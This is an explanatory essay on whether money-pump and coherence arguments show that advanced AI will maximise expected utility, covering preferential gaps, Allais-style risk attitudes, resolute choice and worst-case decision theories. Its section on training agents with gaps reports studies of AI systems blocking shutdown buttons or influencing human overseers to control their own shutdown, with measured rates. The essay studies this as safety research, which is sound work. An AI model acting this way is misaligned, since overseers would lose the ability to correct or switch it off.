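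He is right that none of the theorems on his list establishes the conclusion alone, and Yudkowsky's many theorems in favour of expected utility don't help much if they all either assume completeness or are about something else. But the commenters were right that a theorem can support part of the argument. If there were convincing money pumps for completeness and transitivity, someone could add the complete class theorem and recover most of the argument. One commenter tried to do this by swapping any two goods between which an agent had no preference, in whichever direction helped him complete a money pump. He didn't expect the agent to object.

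### An egg, an album and a dollar

Thornley illustrates a preferential gap, like the one between the jobs in Leeds and Lisbon, with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who has no preference between them may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A and has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with A+.

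1. A trader offers B in exchange for A+. The agent has no preference either way, and accepts.
2. The trader offers A in exchange for B. Again the agent has no preference, and accepts.

The agent has the egg it started with and has lost the dollar. It would rather have made no trades, so it has pursued a dominated strategy. Thornley attributes this money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997.

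This agent could have refused either trade without acting against any preference, whereas the agent that paid a penny for each swap of fruit was always offered something it preferred to what it had. To protect itself, this agent only needs a rule for choices that its preferences don't settle. Thornley proposes that it should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took B instead, and A is worse than A+, so under this rule it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. Refusing isn't a sacrifice, because the agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

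Thornley proves that this rule never makes the agent refuse something it wants, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it works out what it would do later before deciding what to do now. For simple swaps, this follows from transitivity. Suppose the agent has given up A+ for B, and someone then offers it C in exchange for B. The rule forbids the swap only if A+ ≻ C, and the agent wants the swap only if C ≻ B. If both hold, then A+ ≻ B, and an agent with that preference would not have given up A+ for B.

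In simple swaps, then, the agent doesn't need to know what is coming. It does need foresight if it gives up A+ for a later choice, because the options in that choice might all be worse than A+.

The rule is too strict in one kind of case. Suppose the agent swaps the egg and the dollar for a lottery ticket that it thinks is worth more, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers it the egg alone, it should accept, but the rule forbids this because the egg alone is worse than the egg with a dollar. The agent would end up a dollar short through bad luck, and nothing is wrong with its preferences. When a commenter raised a case of this kind, Thornley restricted the rule to situations in which the agent has learned nothing relevant since it turned the better option down.

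John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier suggested a simpler rule: trade only for something you strictly prefer to what you have. An agent following this rule keeps the egg with a dollar when the trader offers the album, and so avoids a loss. But suppose it starts with the egg alone, and the trader is willing to swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg with a dollar. The agent refuses the album, so it never gets the dollar. Thornley concludes from this that Wentworth's rule still leads to dominated strategies.

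Thornley's rule doesn't obviously do better here, at least as he words it, because the agent hasn't turned anything down before its first choice. To be sure of avoiding the loss, the agent should also compare whole plans. It can rule out making no trades, since that leaves it with A, while making both gets it A+. It can still stop at the album, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. An agent that compares plans at the start, and then keeps to one it doesn't think worse than another, can avoid both the lost dollar and the missed dollar without deciding whether it prefers the egg to the album.

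Gustafsson thinks an agent cannot rationally take account of what it has turned down. He defends Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. When the agent holds the album and can have the egg, the dollar it once had is out of reach, so taking the egg is rational. But the two trades together are irrational, and Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. The irrational choice must therefore be the first trade, in which the agent gave up A+. He uses this result to build a money pump in which the agent's preferences force it to lose.

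Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, a forecast about AI needs a different premise. As Thornley points out, it has to be true that advanced AI systems *will in fact* ignore the options they have turned down. That is hard to believe of a system that can keep a record of its past offers and loses money if it doesn't consult them. The engineering and training that Bales expects to remove exploitable behaviour could remove it by teaching the system to consult the record, and leave its preferences as they were. (The same question about ignoring the past comes up for agents that treat risk differently, which can avoid some losses by sticking to earlier plans.)

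Thornley's defence is weaker for agents that violate transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a penny to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A, ending up with A and two pence less. Thornley replies that an agent that foresees these trades will take A at the start. But he admits in the comments that he has become less convinced that it's reasonable to assume such foresight when predicting AI, and that without it the money pump seems to work. "So maybe we do in fact have reason to expect" transitive preferences, he writes. He did not make the same concession about completeness, the main subject of his post.

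### Whether it pays to fill the gaps

An agent that can avoid losses might still do better with complete preferences. Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that an agent with preferential gaps gains by filling them. Commenters on Thornley's post made related arguments. One was that an agent can be dominated without ever handing over money, because it can also lose out by passing up free money.

An agent with a preferential gap between two options can still be paid to trade one for the other. A person with no preference between an apple and a banana will swap one for the other if she also gets $10,000. Another commenter compared her to a dealer who buys at one price, sells at a higher one, and doesn't trade at prices in between.

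But she can miss out on a gain by doing nothing when the offers are uncertain. Suppose she has a few apples and bananas, and a coin toss will decide which of two offers she gets. On heads she can give up one banana for two apples, and on tails one apple for two bananas. If she has no preference between accepting and refusing either offer, she may refuse whichever one comes. If she instead decided beforehand to accept whichever one came, she would gain, on average, half an apple and half a banana. If each extra apple matters to her as much as the one before, and the same is true of bananas, this plan is better for her at every exchange rate between the two.

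The example shows that a person with gaps in her preferences has a reason to make commitments, but it's much less clear that she has a reason to get rid of the gaps. She already prefers accepting both offers to refusing both, because accepting both is better however apples are weighed against bananas. If she compares whole plans, she can adopt that one and still have no opinion on whether one apple is better than one banana. She will behave more like an expected utility maximiser the more of her trades she can plan together, but she will still leave two plans unranked when neither is better on every way of weighing the fruit.

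Another commenter thought that indifference would at least protect an agent that didn't know what trades were coming. Thornley answered that complete preferences don't give full protection either. An agent might pass up A because it expects a choice between A+ (slightly better than A) and A− (slightly worse), then find that the choice is actually between A− and something worse still. It ends up with A− when it could have had A. Its mistaken expectation caused the loss, and different preferences would not have prevented it.

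One commenter suggested that a highly intelligent system might leave some options unranked because complete preferences would take too much computation, or because it had learned human values and copied the gaps in them. Another expected an advanced AI that had no preference to think harder when the stakes were high, and to form one. Both views are plausible, and money-pump arguments give no grounds for choosing between them. An AI system that often has to trade money against time has good reasons to settle on an exchange rate, but it may have no reason to settle on one between an egg and an album if nobody will ever offer it that choice.

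### Gaps that an observer might never see

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purposes. In a footnote, he explains that Thornley wants to know whether advanced AI will decide by maximising expected utility, while Bales only wants a model of how it will behave. He doesn't say why this difference matters, but an objection in the comments on Thornley's post suggests a reason.

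According to this objection, an agent that follows Thornley's rule will eventually appear to have complete preferences. Once it has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, it can never go back to the egg alone, so from then on it acts as if it preferred the album to the egg. Each choice restricts later ones, and a trader who meets the agent after it has been trading for long enough may see only fixed preferences.

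Thornley accepts that the agent must act as if its preferences were complete once it has made a wide enough variety of decisions, but he says this might take a very long time or never happen. For example, after taking the album, the agent could still accept or decline an offer of the egg with two dollars.

So Bales could be right about a single system with a long history. But a developer can run many copies of an AI system from the same starting point. If the system has a preferential gap, some copies will take the album and others the egg, and they will still divide when the egg comes with a dollar. Copies of an expected utility maximiser could also divide if the album and the egg were exactly tied, but they would all take the egg once it came with a dollar. This matters for prediction, because someone who knows only that each copy will behave like some maximiser doesn't know which one.

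Someone could still fit a utility function to all these choices by describing the outcomes differently, so that "the egg, after giving up a dollar" is a different outcome from "the egg". Thornley replies that if outcomes are counted this way, coherence arguments can no longer be used to predict anything. Suppose an agent pays to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and will probably stop, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Anyone who uses a coherence argument to predict that it will stop is assuming that it cares about flavours. Likewise, if the agent choosing between eggs and albums cares about those items rather than sequences of trades, its preferences are incomplete.

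### Training agents to have gaps

One critic challenged Thornley to describe a system that had incomplete preferences but was powerful, economically useful and didn't seem "very dumb". Thornley has since worked on building one, because he thinks incomplete preferences could make AI systems safer.

Thornley worries that an AI system with the wrong goals will resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses a shutdown button. If such an agent's preferences meet some fairly ordinary conditions, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed when it thinks it can achieve more by staying on, and try to get the button pressed when it thinks it would do better switched off. Completeness is one of the conditions, so Thornley proposes to train agents that violate it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,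 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a related approach, and models shutdown as a game in which a human tells an AI system both what she prefers and whether to switch off. One of the model's conditions is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about everything else don't depend on each other.

Thornley proposes that an agent should have no preference between any two courses of events in which it runs for different lengths of time, but ordinary preferences between those in which it runs for the same time. It might prefer making $10 to making $5 before a shutdown at noon, but have no preference between either of these and making any amount before a shutdown at midnight.

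In practice an agent rarely knows how long it will run. Thornley has argued that under some further conditions his agents will follow a modified version of expected utility theory, which *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The agent works out how well each option would turn out for each possible length of run, and adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is. If the same lengths are possible under both options, it takes the one with the higher total.

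Suppose an agent can spend a little effort blocking the shutdown button. This cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10% but makes the agent's work slightly worse. The utilities are invented for illustration.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Utility if early | Utility if late | Expected utility | Unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
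| Block the button | 10% | 3.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |

An expected utility maximiser blocks the shutdown button, but Thornley's agent doesn't, because blocking it makes things slightly worse no matter when the shutdown comes, and the agent gives no weight to the improved chance of a late shutdown. It acts like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it gets switched off.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents can be trained to have such preferences. They counted an agent as preferring X to Y if it reliably chose X, and as lacking a preference if it chose between them at random. The agents moved around a small grid and collected coins. In the main example, a run ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The most valuable coin it could reach was worth 2 in a short run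 and 3 in a long one.

An ordinary reward for coins teaches an agent to press the button every time. Thornley and colleagues changed the reward so that an agent earned less for choosing a length it had already chosen often. They arranged the runs in series, and multiplied the reward in each run by

$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}$$

where *N* is how many times the agent has already chosen that length in the series, *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *λ* was 0.9. In the third run of a series with two lengths, an agent that had chosen the long run twice would have its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it did so again, and by about 1.11 if it switched to the short run. They also divided each coin's value by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The agent could not tell which run of the series it was in, so it couldn't take turns. The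 best it could do was to choose the length at random and then collect the best coin available.

The team trained ten agents with this reward and ten with the ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. They scored how evenly each agent divided its choices between the two lengths, from 0 if it always chose the same length to 1 for a 50–50 split. The agents with the new reward averaged 0.99, and the others 0.20. The team also measured what share of the available coin value each agent collected, given the length it had chosen. The new agents scored 0.90 and the others 0.94.

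Random choice alone doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, so a test also has to make one of the options better. In a further test, the team varied the value of one coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other, without adjusting the reward for the difference. As long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, the agents scored above 0.5 for evenness, which means they chose the less frequent length more than about a tenth of the time. Within that range, they were more likely to choose the better coin but didn't always do so. This is a gap by the team's definition, although a person with a gap between an egg and an album might not be swayed at all by a dollar added to one of them.

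These agents learned one grid at a time and stored what they learned in a table. Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 unseen ones. The agents with gaps scored about 0.75 for evenness with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another, while those with the ordinary reward scored 0 with both. The agents with gaps also collected coins better on the new grids, given the length of run they chose, scoring 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents, which had done better on the training grids. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept their agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

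They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the problem. On 1,000 new prompts with larger coins, a model trained with the ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the more valuable coin. The model trained with the new reward did so 436 times, and the other 564 times it took the best coin available without pressing the button. It never chose a worse coin than it could have had in a run of the same length.

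The language model got a perfect score for collecting coins, but leaving options unranked can still reduce the total value it collects. In a prompt where the coins are worth 2 and 4, a model that divides its choices evenly collects 3 on average, while an ordinary model collects 4. The measure deliberately excludes this difference, because an agent that always chose the 4 would have a preference about how long to run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure usefulness in the everyday sense. They expect Thornley's agents to be useful in that sense too when the agents are uncertain how long they will run, but they had not yet tested this.

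An agent that chooses at random how long to run might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that it won't, because resisting usually has a downside, and an agent willing to leave the outcome to chance would be foolish to accept that downside to change the odds. They present this as a plausible argument that still needs evidence, and the first results are mixed. Cullen and colleagues gave their models 100 scenarios in which influencing a human overseer would bring a higher expected reward. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the model with gaps in its preferences did so 47% of the time. The drop is large, but an agent that followed Thornley's modified theory would never influence the overseer, and 47% is about what one would expect from a model that had merely learned to choose at random.

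A later version of the work, described in the team's post *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gives stronger evidence from two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cullen and colleagues tested them in situations unlike those in training, where a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down. Training with the new reward roughly halved the average probability that a model would do so. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's, which had started lower at 0.42, fell to 0.23. Before the training, influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts. Afterwards, this was true of 1% of prompts for Qwen and almost none for Llama. The models had therefore learned more than to choose at random, but they would still give something up to influence the shutdown about a quarter of the time.

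These small agents show that an agent can be good at a task without having complete preferences, but they are weak evidence about what will happen to highly capable systems under years of commercial pressure. Nobody in these experiments tried to trade with the agents, so the results don't show whether an agent trained this way would learn to remember the options it had turned down. The gaps in their preferences also took deliberate work to produce. With an ordinary reward, the neural networks and the language model chose one length of run practically every time. If developers keep rewarding systems with a single score for everything they do, the systems may well end up ranking whatever affects the score, even though no money pump forces them to.

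## The view that an agent can treat risk differently without loss

An agent can rank every pair of options without cycles and still depart from expected utility theory. For example, it might give the worst outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities. Its preferences would then violate the independence axiom. A diner satisfies this axiom when a chance of getting soup makes no difference to her choice between fish and lamb. In Yudkowsky's example of the switch, a person whose preferences violated independence lost two pence. Some economists and philosophers blame such losses on how a person makes a series of decisions, and see nothing wrong with her attitude to risk.

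Yudkowsky's example was a variant of a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The original is easiest to follow as a raffle with a hundred equally likely numbers.

| Option | Numbers 1–89 | Numbers 90–99 | Number 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Mixed gamble | £1m | £5m | Nothing |
| 11% chance of £1m | Nothing | £1m | £1m |
| 10% chance of £5m | Nothing | £5m | Nothing |

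Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large* that most people prefer the sure £1 million to the mixed gamble, and that many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. They won't accept a 1% risk of getting nothing when they could have £1 million for certain, but they accept an extra 1% risk when they will probably get nothing anyway.

On numbers 1 to 89, the sure million and the mixed gamble pay the same as each other, and so do the other two options. Without those numbers, both choices are between a million on eleven numbers and five million on ten of them. Independence requires the agent to ignore numbers 1 to 89, so anyone who prefers the sure million must also prefer the 11% chance of a million. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes allows an expected utility maximiser to prefer the sure million in one choice and the 10% chance of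 five million in the other.

One possible reply is that getting nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million, which makes it a different outcome. That may be true of people, and it would make their choices consistent with the axiom. But an observer who can add feelings or histories to the outcomes can make almost any behaviour look consistent, including that of the agent that paid to go round a cycle of ice-cream flavours. The more interesting defence of these preferences does not redescribe the prizes.

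### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak published that defence as a book in 2013. Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review that shares its title with the book, explains that Buchak offers a rival account of ideal rationality, where many earlier theories of this kind only tried to describe how people in fact choose. Buchak calls it *risk-weighted expected utility* theory. To score a gamble, the agent lists its outcomes from worst to best and calculates

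$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

where $u_1$ is the utility of the worst outcome, $u_i$ is the utility of the *i*-th worst, and $p_i$ is the probability of getting an outcome at least that good. The agent starts from the utility it is certain to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of its chance of getting that improvement or better. If *r(p)* = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious agent has *r(p)* = *p*², so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

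Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, £1 million a utility of 1 and £5 million a utility of 2. The value of the mixed gamble starts at 0, the utility of its worst outcome. The 99% chance of at least £1 million adds 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801, and the 10% chance of the further step to £5 million adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
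| Mixed gamble | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of £1m | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of £5m | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The cautious agent makes the same two choices as most people. An expected utility maximiser with these utilities would gamble both times.

When *r(p)* = *p*², the score is the average utility the agent would get if it drew twice, independently, from the gamble and had to keep the worse result. Such an agent is pessimistic without being mistaken about the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the risk function to a policy for sharing goods among an agent's possible future selves, because it determines how much the interests of the luckier selves count.

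Buchak's agent can be cautious even if each extra pound matters to it as much as the last. In expected utility theory, the only way to represent caution about money is to give each extra pound less utility than the last, as Bernoulli did to explain why a lottery ticket is worth less to a pauper than to a rich man. Buchak separates how much an agent values a prize from its attitude to risk. She also proves a representation theorem, which recovers an agent's probabilities, utilities and risk function from its preferences if they satisfy her weaker axioms. Someone who knew all three could predict this agent as precisely as they could predict an expected utility maximiser.

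### Selling a million pounds for less

The agent faces a problem when it makes the first Allais choice in stages. Suppose it holds a raffle ticket that pays £1 million on numbers 1 to 89. If any other number comes up, the agent can choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of £5 million.

If the agent reaches this choice, it will gamble, because the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.653 and the sure million scores 1. At the start, however, it would rather not gamble later, because the ticket with the later gamble amounts to the mixed gamble, which scores 0.9901, while the ticket without it pays a million on every number and so scores 1.

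Now a broker offers the agent a guaranteed prize with a utility of 0.995 in exchange for the ticket. The agent foresees that it will gamble, so it values the ticket at 0.9901 and accepts. If utility increases linearly with money from nothing to £1 million, the agent has sold the ticket for £995,000. It could have had the full million, whatever number came up, by keeping the ticket and declining the gamble.

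The same agent would sometimes refuse free information. Suppose it must choose between the sure million and the mixed gamble, and a friend offers to tell it first whether its number is above 89. If it learns that the number is above 89, it will gamble, so it would give up as much as 0.0099 of utility to avoid being told. This would be an awkward trait in an AI system that has to gather information for its work. The Encyclopedia lists the refusal of free information among the worries about theories without the independence axiom.

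Briggs explains that Buchak's reply depends on how the agent makes a series of choices. A *naive* agent takes the next step that looks best, without asking what it will do afterwards. Buchak thinks this is a poor model of rational choice. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and picks the best step given those predictions. The agent that sold its ticket was sophisticated. Buchak argues that it did not pass up anything better, because it chooses one act at a time and could not choose the whole sequence of keeping the ticket and then declining the gamble.

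This may show that the agent isn't irrational, but it doesn't help with the forecast about AI. A developer who compared the agent with a system that kept the ticket and took the million would find that the agent ended up with £5,000 less, and would have a reason to fix whatever caused the difference.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson constructs another sequence against the Allais preferences. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads the agent gets the 11% chance of £1 million, and on tails it gets the mixed gamble. After the toss, a trader offers, for a small fee, to replace the 11% chance with the 10% chance of £5 million, or the mixed gamble with the sure million. The agent wants to trade whichever way the coin lands.

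Before the toss, the agent has a 50% chance of £1 million, a 5% chance of £5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. If it is going to trade after either result, its chances are the same, minus the fee. So an agent that foresees the trades will pay a slightly smaller fee in advance to avoid them, leaving it with its original chances minus that smaller fee. Caution can't justify the payment, because the risks are the same with or without the trades. Unlike Gustafsson's argument for the full independence axiom, this one doesn't assume complete preferences, so the case for leaving some options unranked doesn't answer it.

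### Keeping to a plan

An agent can avoid all these losses by choosing the best plan at the start and carrying it out. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, *resolute choice*, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent keeps its raffle ticket, declines the gamble if its number is above 89, and collects a million. It lets its friend reveal whether the number is above 89, since the news won't change what it does. In Gustafsson's sequence, it plans not to trade and follows that plan.

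The economist Mark Machina reaches a similar result without asking the agent to act against its current preferences. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he argues that a risk still matters to an agent after the danger has passed, because the agent has borne it. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The coin favours her daughter. Her son points out that she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks for another toss. She refuses because he has had his chance.

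The raffle agent can reason in the same way. When a number above 89 comes up, it remembers that it began with an 89% chance of a million and evaluates its remaining options as parts of that original gamble. The sure million still scores 1 and the 10/11 gamble still scores 0.9901, so it has no reason to abandon its plan.

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond gave a reason to reject both defences. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) presents an AI-written summary of Hammond's paper that Hammond approved. Hammond considers decision trees, diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes. He assumes that if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both. He also assumes that an agent's choice at any point depends only on the part of the tree still ahead. He derives completeness,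 transitivity and independence by applying these two premises to every finite tree. Adding a continuity condition yields expected utility maximisation.

His premises rule out the Allais preferences as follows.

1. Faced only with a sure million or a 10/11 chance of £5 million, the agent gambles.
2. It must therefore gamble when it reaches that choice in the raffle, because nothing ahead of it is different.
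3. The raffle makes the same consequences achievable as a single choice between the sure million and the mixed gamble, so the agent must take the mixed gamble there too. But it prefers the sure million.

McClennen and Machina both deny the second step. Hammond's theorem shows what they have to deny, but not that an agent will lose anything as a result. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) again uses finite trees that include "continuation subtrees", the parts that remain after some of the branching is over.

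Gustafsson argues directly against resolute choice. If the agent still prefers to gamble when the time comes to choose, he thinks it is irrational not to, whatever it decided earlier. If adopting the plan changed its preferences, then it has avoided the loss by giving up the preferences it was supposed to be defending. The agent might instead care about having kept to its plan, but Gustafsson sees no reason why it should once the considerations that supported the plan no longer apply. He would presumably also say that the first toss in Machina's example should not affect what the mother wants now, because it is over.

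He argues that a person who has made a plan can normally still break it. If she can make herself unable to deviate by removing the later option, that is an extra choice at the start that the original problem didn't include. A trader can also attach a cost to that choice to make it unattractive.

### Whether a machine could keep its word to itself

Gustafsson's objections are again about rationality. An AI system that declines the gamble because of an earlier plan still gets its full million, even if a philosopher can find fault with its reasons, so the engineers and investors in Bales's argument would not object.

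A program can also commit itself in ways a person can't. It can write out what it will do for every possible raffle number and hand the list to a simpler program that only follows it. Gustafsson is right that this adds an option to the decision tree, and that a trader could in principle charge for it. But predicting an AI system's behaviour depends on the trees it will actually face, and in most of them, saving a list of instructions costs almost nothing.

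Other features of AI systems make plans harder to keep. One copy may start a long task and another may finish it with only a summary of the earlier work. Operators may change the instructions halfway through. A plan also covers only the situations the system foresaw, so the system must distinguish an ordinary temptation to abandon the plan from new information that gives it a good reason to change course. If it treats every surprise as a reason to start afresh, it can lose money in any sequence of choices it didn't foresee. Whether an AI system could keep to a plan better than a person therefore depends heavily on how its developers store and protect the plan, although it very likely could on short tasks with known options.

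Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI agents, has a related objection to independence. In a footnote, Bales acknowledges Garrabrant's 2022 suggestion that the argument from exploitation fails under a rival to the two standard versions of decision theory. Yudkowsky's example of the switch assumes that when the coin lands tails, the person chooses as though what would have happened on heads no longer matters. Garrabrant denies that an agent has to choose this way after an observation. An *updateless* agent picks the policy that looked best before it observed anything, and acts on it.

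A standard thought experiment shows why an agent might want to be updateless. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $50. On heads, it gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is clearly worth having. Once the coin has landed on tails, an agent that considers only that outcome will keep its $50, but the predictor would have foreseen this and given it nothing on heads. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

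The thought experiment makes the switch argument look weaker, because an agent that still gives weight to heads after a coin lands tails can leave Yudkowsky's switch where it first wanted it and lose nothing. The experiment isn't itself a counterexample to independence, since what the agent gets on heads depends on what it would do on tails. Garrabrant claims that an updateless agent could rank policies by something other than expected utility, and that the usual argument gives it no reason to stop. He doesn't claim that such agents must violate independence, and people who study them usually describe them as maximising expected utility over policies.

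Garrabrant said that machine-learning systems would probably not be updateless by the time humans lose control, but he thought that systems able to inspect and modify themselves might quickly become so. If he is right, this argument for independence is weakest for the self-repairing machine that Omohundro had in mind.

### When the gamble is the whole run

Anyone who defends Buchak's agent by having it choose whole plans should also apply its risk function to whole plans. The agent then behaves much more like an expected utility maximiser.

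Thoma and Weisberg show this for the Allais choices. A person who wins a million could still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, so the "sure" million is a gamble over how her life will go. Treating it as a single outcome makes no difference in expected utility theory, because replacing several outcomes with their average leaves the sum unchanged, but it can change the score in Buchak's theory. With *r(p)* = *p*², an equal chance of utilities of 0, 1 and 2 scores 5/9. The score falls to 4/9 if the agent combines the two lower outcomes into one and values it at 1/4, the risk-weighted score of an even chance of 0 or 1. Buchak therefore holds that outcomes must specify everything the agent cares about.

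Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a narrow bell curve (standard deviation 0.2) centred on its utility, to represent how the rest of life might turn out. The sure million now scores about 0.887 and the mixed gamble 0.900, so the cautious agent takes the mixed gamble. It still prefers the 10% chance of £5 million, so it makes the same choices as the expected utility maximiser.

They also tried more cautious functions, from *p*² up to *p*¹⁰. As caution increases, the agent comes to prefer the 11% chance of £1 million before it returns to preferring the sure million, so it never has both of the usual preferences. Both preferences return if the standard deviation is halved to 0.1 and *p* is raised to the power 2.05. But a person would then have to be almost completely certain that bad luck could never cancel out the benefit of a million pounds.

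A possible reply from McClennen, which Thoma and Weisberg discuss, is that an agent has to stop looking ahead somewhere and may decide for itself which outcomes to treat as final. This is easier to accept for some AI systems than for people. A system that exists to settle one transaction has a natural point at which to stop, unlike one that manages investments for years.

An agent's caution also fades when it considers many small gambles together. With *r(p)* = *p*² and utility linear in dollars, the agent rejects an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100, an example Thoma and Weisberg give to show how extreme its caution is. If it is offered a hundred independent bets like this and considers each one separately, it rejects them all. As a package, the bets pay $9,950 on average, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of an overall loss, and the agent values them at about $8,800 by its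 own formula. So an agent that plans widely enough to avoid money pumps will also accept most small favourable bets. Its unusual attitude to risk will mainly affect its choices about a few large gambles whose risk it can't spread.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also recommends considering the whole run of choices. It argues that dropping independence leads to neither irrationality nor exploitation, and favours *ergodicity economics*, which ranks repeated gambles by how wealth grows over time. Suppose a bet adds 50% to an investor's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. It gains 5% on average, yet one head and one tail leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had. Ergodicity economics rightly implies that she shouldn't repeatedly stake everything on this bet. But in such cases, maximising long-run growth is the same as maximising expected utility, with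 utility equal to the logarithm of wealth, so the example supports caution with repeated bets without giving a reason to drop independence.

### Preparing for the worst case

So far the agent has known the odds, but an AI system often won't. Some researchers propose that it should then guard against the worst case. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is one such theory. It starts from the problem that an AI system is smaller than the world it has to predict, so the truth may not be among the hypotheses it can represent. The agent therefore uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set.

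A problem made famous by Daniel Ellsberg and discussed by Gustafsson shows how this rule violates independence. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
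| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that judges each bet by its worst case prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses its preference. Many people make the same choices.

The reversal causes the same trouble as before. Suppose the agent plans to bet on "black or yellow" and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it considers only what remains, red has a worst case of 1/3 and black a worst case of 0, so it wants to switch to red. If the agent expects to switch, it values its position at only 1/3 and would accept a sure payment worth slightly more than that, although its original plan guaranteed 2/3.

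Infra-Bayesianism deals with this by having the agent keep a record, for every distribution in its set, of what its policy would have earned in the branches that didn't happen. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent still counts what it would have won on yellow. If the urn holds *b* black balls, keeping to black is worth *b*/90 + (60 − *b*)/90, which is always 2/3. Switching to red is worth 30/90 + (60 − *b*)/90, which falls to 1/3 if there are no yellow balls, so the agent keeps to black. Like Machina's mother, it still takes account of chances that are over, but here the mathematics includes a rule to do so.

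Another solution from economics is to restrict the set of distributions. According to Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's *rectangularity* condition lets an agent calculate worst-case preferences one step at a time. Roughly, the agent must be willing to combine any of its views about whether the ball is yellow with any of its views about what follows if it isn't. In Ellsberg's urn, it would have to combine "no balls are yellow" with "every ball that isn't yellow is red", and so allow that all the balls are red, although it knows that 60 are black or yellow. The worst-case probability of drawing a black or yellow ball then drops to 0. The agent is consistent at every step, but it loses the preference that the worst-case rule was meant to explain. Savochkin and colleagues find a similar restriction in another model of unknown odds, which they could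 reconcile with step-by-step choice in fewer situations than one might expect.

A worst-case agent could be useful where a single error could be disastrous, but its behaviour depends heavily on which possibilities its set includes. If the set is too broad, almost every action has a terrible worst case, and the agent has little basis for choosing between actions.

### A penny against any risk

Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for independence, even if a resolute agent can avoid the pump. For continuity, the axiom that some small enough risk is always worth taking, he offers a weaker argument, which he calls almost a money-pump argument.

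It applies to the commuter who would rather walk to work than take a free ride with any risk of putting her in hospital. She would also rather pay a penny for a perfectly safe ride than walk. By transitivity, she prefers the safe ride for a penny to the free but risky one, whether the risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion.

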